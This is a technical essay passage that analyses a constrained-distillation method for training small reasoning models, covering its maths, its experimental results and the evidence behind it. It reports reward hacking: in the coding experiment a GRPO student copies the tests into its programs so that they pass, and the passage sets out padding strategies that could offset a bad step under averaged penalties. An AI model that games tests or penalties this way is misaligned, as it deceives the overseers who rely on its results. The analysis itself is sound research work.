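The usual way to combine an answer check with a teacher is to maximise R − λD, where R is the reward from the answer check, D measures how far the student departs from the teacher, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zimmer and colleagues object that this allows *compensation*, in which a student offsets one very bad step with safe text elsewhere.

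A token's surprisal is −log of the probability the teacher gives it. Suppose a 20-token solution contains one token with a surprisal of 9 nats, which means the teacher gave it a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The other 19 tokens have a surprisal of 0.1 nats each, so the average is 0.55. If the student adds 180 tokens of stock phrases at 0.1 nats each, the average falls to 0.14, even though the 9-nat token is still there.

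This works only if the penalty is divided by length. With a plain sum, the stock phrases would raise the total from 10.9 to 28.9. *The Weakest Link* describes the usual penalty both as an average and as a sum, but the argument about safe text applies only to the average. A sum has a related weakness, because it ignores how the penalty is spread across tokens. In the paper's proof, one solution has two tokens with penalties of 1 each and earns a reward of 1. Another has tokens with penalties of 2 and 0 and earns slightly more through a hack. The sums are equal, so the hacked solution has the higher reward after the penalty, whatever the value of λ.

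### A limit on the running average

Zimmer and colleagues' rule is that the average cost must stay at or below a limit d after the first token, after the first two, and so on to the end:

(C₀ + C₁ + … + C_T₋₁) / T ≤ d for every T

where C₀ is the cost of the first token. Suppose d is 0.5 and the first five tokens cost 0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The running averages are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.46. The third token breaches the limit, and the solution has failed even though the average later drops below 0.5. In the proof's example, with a limit of 1, the hack fails at its first token.

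A solution that breaches the limit gets a reward of −20 instead of 0 or 1. Suppose only the lucky one of the four pencil solutions breaches it. The rewards are then 1 for the sound solution, −20 for the lucky one and 0 for each wrong one, which give ordinary GRPO advantages of +0.65, −1.73 and +0.54. Training therefore encourages wrong answers almost as much as right ones while breaches are common. Once breaches are rare, training works like GRPO with an answer check, and a lucky solution that stays within the limit gets the same reward as a sound one.

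Because a breach can be detected immediately, the student can also learn from tokens it did not write. The teacher produces a probability for every possible next token in one pass. If the first nine tokens have a total negative log-probability of 3 nats under the teacher and d is 0.5, the tenth can add at most 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 nats, so any token to which the teacher gives a probability below 13.5% would breach the limit. The method averages over all possible next tokens instead of relying on the ones the student samples, which reduces noise in the training signal.

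The teacher is needed only during training, to calculate penalties. Sauté, an earlier method for safe RL, gives the learner its remaining budget at each step, which in distillation would mean running the teacher alongside the student even after training. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the remaining budget depends only on the text so far, which the student already has as input, so the student can learn which continuations lead to penalties without being given the budget.

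This also means that nothing enforces the limit once the student is in use. The paper proves that as the penalty grows without bound, an optimal student breaches the limit with probability zero, provided some student can meet it and still earn a finite reward. With a penalty of 20, a student that sometimes breaches the limit can still score higher than one that never does. For example, a student that answers correctly 80% of the time and breaches the limit in 1% of solutions averages 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.59, while one that never breaches it but is right half the time averages 0.5. Zimmer and colleagues report nearly full compliance in training and about 80% on test problems.

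The idea of dropping the budget from the state comes from an earlier version of the method, described in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which limited the summed KL divergence. Because a sum grows with every token, this limit discourages long solutions. However, the reported divergences, mostly between 0.14 and 0.3, look more like averages per token, so the code may have differed from the formula. The penalty also grew with the student's divergence from the teacher, because a flat penalty would not have distinguished small breaches from large ones. The earlier method lost some accuracy compared with GRPO. On GSM-Symbolic, a test that varies the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, the Qwen student answered 70.8% correctly, compared with 75.9% for GRPO. On GSM8K, a Llama student answered 38.4% correctly, compared with 49.7% for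 GRPO.

### Strict at the start, loose at the end

The new rule is meant to keep one very bad token from going unnoticed in a long solution. *The Weakest Link* proves that the token at index k, counting from zero, can deviate from the teacher by at most (k + 1)d. The table gives the largest possible deviation for d = 0.5, first when the earlier tokens deviate by zero and then when they average 0.3 nats.

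| Token | Index k | Most it can cost (nats) | Teacher's probability at that cost | Most it can cost if earlier tokens average 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 10th | 9 | 5 | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 100th | 99 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 20.3 |
| 400th | 399 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 80.3 |

By the 400th token, the limit does not protect against a single bad token. At the last token of a solution, it is the same as a limit on the overall average. The rule stops later text from making up for an earlier breach, but it still lets earlier text offset a later one. If the hack in the paper's proof had strayed from the teacher by 0 and then 2, its running averages would have been 0 and 1, and it would have passed.

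Zimmer and colleagues got their best results with an even looser limit, d = 1.39. If earlier tokens average 0.3 nats, this limit allows a one-in-a-million token from the 13th token onwards. The GRPO student added the remoras to the whale after about 80 words and two equations, so the limit could hardly have caught that step.

A student could also learn to exploit the credit. With d = 0.5, a token that adds 8 nats breaches the limit if it follows ten tokens averaging 0.3, because the running average reaches 1.0. If the student first restates the question in 30 tokens that add 0.05 each, the average after the bad token is 0.30. Repetition would also keep the average low, since Yu and colleagues found that a teacher usually continues a loop once it has started. The incentive exists, though nobody has reported a student doing this under the constraint.

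The rule may be too strict at the start of a solution. With d = 1.39 the teacher must give the first token a probability of at least 25%, and with d = 0.69 at least 50%. Very few reasoning errors occur in the first word, so the limit controls phrasing there.

Zimmer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first, a separate limit on each token, would fail too many solutions, because spaces and formatting symbols can be improbable without being wrong. The second is a sliding window, which averages only the most recent tokens. They reject it on the grounds that later safe text could repair a breach. That objection is weak, because the running average can recover too. A breach is permanent because the rule counts the worst value so far, and it could do the same with windows. With a 20-token window and d = 0.5, no token could contribute more than 10 nats. PURE's minimum-form credit similarly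 counts a bad step equally wherever it occurs.

### What the constrained students learned

In the main experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, once on MATH and once on GSM8K (tested on GSM-Symbolic). A 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from an 11-billion-parameter teacher on MATH. The baselines were SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, two methods that reward only agreement with the teacher, GRPO with an answer check, and GRPO with the usual soft penalty at five values of λ.

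The main measure is the *Reasoning Success Rate* (RSR), the share of problems for which the final answer is correct and a judge finds no error in the working. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the constrained student (d = 1.39) with GRPO and the best other rival in each setting. The third column of figures is the RSR divided by the share of correct answers. The last column is the share of solutions whose running average never exceeded 0.69, a stricter limit than the constrained students trained with.

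| Setting and training | Correct answer (%) | RSR (%) | Correct answers judged sound (%) | Within 0.69 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH: GRPO | 34.8 | 27.5 | 79.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen, MATH: soft penalty, λ = 0.001 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 85.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen, MATH: constrained | 34.9 | 30.0 | 86.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama, MATH: GRPO | 18.8 | 12.9 | 68.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama, MATH: SFT | 17.5 | 13.6 | 78.0 | 57.7 |
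| Llama, MATH: constrained | 20.5 | 14.1 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen, GSM-Symbolic: GRPO | 76.2 | 64.4 | 84.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, GSM-Symbolic: soft penalty, λ = 0.001 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, GSM-Symbolic: constrained | 76.1 | 65.8 | 86.4 | 83.9 |

The constrained student has the highest RSR each time and, unlike the 2025 method, keeps GRPO's accuracy. But its RSR is only 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points above the next best. On 5,000 MATH problems, the standard error of a rate near 30% is about 0.65 points, so the first lead could easily be due to chance.

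The share of correct answers whose reasoning was judged sound is a more direct measure of false positives. Compared with GRPO, this share rose by seven points for Qwen on MATH and by two on GSM-Symbolic. It did not change for Llama, whose higher RSR under the constraint came entirely from getting more answers right. Tighter limits raised the share further, to 91.5% for Qwen on MATH and 82.4% for Llama with d = 0.29, but accuracy fell to 28.8% and 16.9%. Students that solve fewer problems probably solve mostly the easier ones, where sound reasoning is more common, so the tighter limit may explain only part of the increase. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because a small student cannot carry out everything its teacher does, the difficulty Xu, Su and colleagues illustrated with their two routes.

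The last column is weak evidence about the quality of reasoning. On GSM-Symbolic, 99% of the GRPO student's solutions exceeded the limit, but 64.4% of all its solutions were correct and judged sound, so at least 63% were both sound and over the limit. The opening words may explain this. The GRPO student's printed solution begins "Let's break down the problem", while the printed solutions from students that learned from the teacher begin "To determine". If the teacher gives "Let" a probability below 50%, every solution that starts this way exceeds the limit at its first token. Zimmer and colleagues do not report where in the solutions the breaches occurred, which would show whether the opening words are the cause.

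An annotator who did not know which method had produced each solution checked 60 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still get all 60 right about one time in twenty, and the leads in RSR are smaller than 5 points. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge recognised 67% of flawed solutions on a school arithmetic set and only 42% on PRM800K. The larger judge is presumably better, but it may also miss flaws.

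The judge also compared pairs of solutions that both had the right answer. The constrained student won 56% to 64% of these comparisons, depending on the setting, while GRPO won 26% and 31% in the two Qwen settings. A soft penalty with λ = 0.01 won 68% for Qwen on MATH, more than the constraint did, but only 41% for Llama. The judge's criteria included clarity, structure and completeness as well as rigour, so a student that had learned the teacher's tidy layout could win without reasoning better.

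The programming experiment shows the most blatant reward hacking. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student learned to write short programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and the prompt included the tests each program had to pass. The GRPO student learned to copy the tests into its code. It passed on 92.0% of 500 problems, but the judge accepted only 1.8% of its programs as sound. The constrained student passed on 45.6%, with an RSR of 34.2%. The student trained with the soft penalty at λ = 0.01 passed on 50.4%, with an RSR of 34.0%, which is only one fewer sound program. The teacher clearly helped prevent the copying, but the hard limit was barely better than a well-chosen penalty. Hiding the tests from the student would be a simpler precaution.

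None of these experiments isolates the effect of the running average. Zimmer and colleagues filtered solutions that a student had already written, using the running average and a limit on the total cost separately, and the running average selected sound solutions better. But they did not train a student with a hard limit on the overall average. That limit differs from the running average mainly in how it treats the early part of a solution, so comparing students trained with each would show whether checking every prefix matters.

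The method takes little compute. Training took under 23 hours on one processor, compared with about 16 for GRPO. But it needs the teacher's token probabilities, and the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens. In practice, this limits it to open models from one family.

### Whether probable text is sound text

The constraint can improve reasoning only if solutions that stray from the teacher are more likely to be unsound. Zimmer and colleagues tested this on 60,000 MATH solutions from 12 training runs. They ranked the solutions by their worst running average and compared the ranking with whether each solution was both correct and judged sound. The rank correlation was 0.23, ranging from 0.13 to 0.30 across runs. Measuring departure from the teacher by reverse KL gave 0.22 and by forward KL 0.19, so the simpler measure performed no worse.

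In the quarter of solutions furthest from the teacher, 30.1% were correct and sound, compared with 59.6% in the closest quarter. These rates are hard to reconcile with the main results, where no Qwen student on MATH had an RSR above 30.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The share of correct answers was also higher in the closest quarter, at 63.0% compared with 35.9% in the furthest. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect easy problems, on which students write predictable text and also get the answer right.

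A better test uses only solutions with correct answers. Among those from the GRPO student, the worst running average was 1.09 nats for solutions the judge flagged and 0.92 for the rest. A randomly chosen sound solution is closer to the teacher than a randomly chosen flagged one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the signal is real but weak. A typical flagged solution would still have passed, because 1.09 is below the limit of 1.39.

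Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a valid but unusual step can incur a large penalty. Often the student and teacher differ only in wording. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, examined tokens on which a student and teacher disagreed strongly, and had both models continue from each point. After about 29% of these tokens, the continuations were as similar as after tokens with little disagreement. In one case the student had written "and" where the teacher preferred "then". An improbable token can also start a useful idea. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that RL tends to eliminate such tokens, and that protecting them raised accuracy by 2.66 points.

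Errors, however, can incur only a small penalty for straying from the teacher. Once the GRPO student had added the remoras to the whale, what followed would probably have been predictable to a teacher, as in Thinking Machines' ice-cube puzzle. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) studied problems that a teacher could solve by itself but its student could not. The more of the student's wrong solution the teacher had to continue from, the less often it recovered.

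Two studies of *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is the student model with extra information such as a correct solution, directly compared how the teacher responds to valid and invalid text. *Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, on three sets of science questions, the teacher diverged more from the student over the valid reasoning before the first error than over the sentence containing the error. Starting the training signal at the error and giving the teacher a short corrective hint instead of the full solution made training more stable.

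Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, marked the errors in logic and mathematics solutions and found that seeing the reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities there. On the hardest mathematics problems, it slightly raised the probability a small Qwen teacher gave to the student's wrong tokens, and a larger teacher did no better. The teacher's scores also did not reliably distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. These experiments measure the effect of seeing a reference, not the likelihood that Zimmer and colleagues used, but they suggest that predicting the next token involves little checking.

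Maniparambil and colleagues then had models write a critique instead. Given the same reference, GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions. With that critique in its context, the scoring teacher reacted clearly at the errors and gave the student's wrong tokens less probability. The 1.7-billion-parameter student found errors in only about 20% of its own solutions, and its critiques had a much smaller effect.
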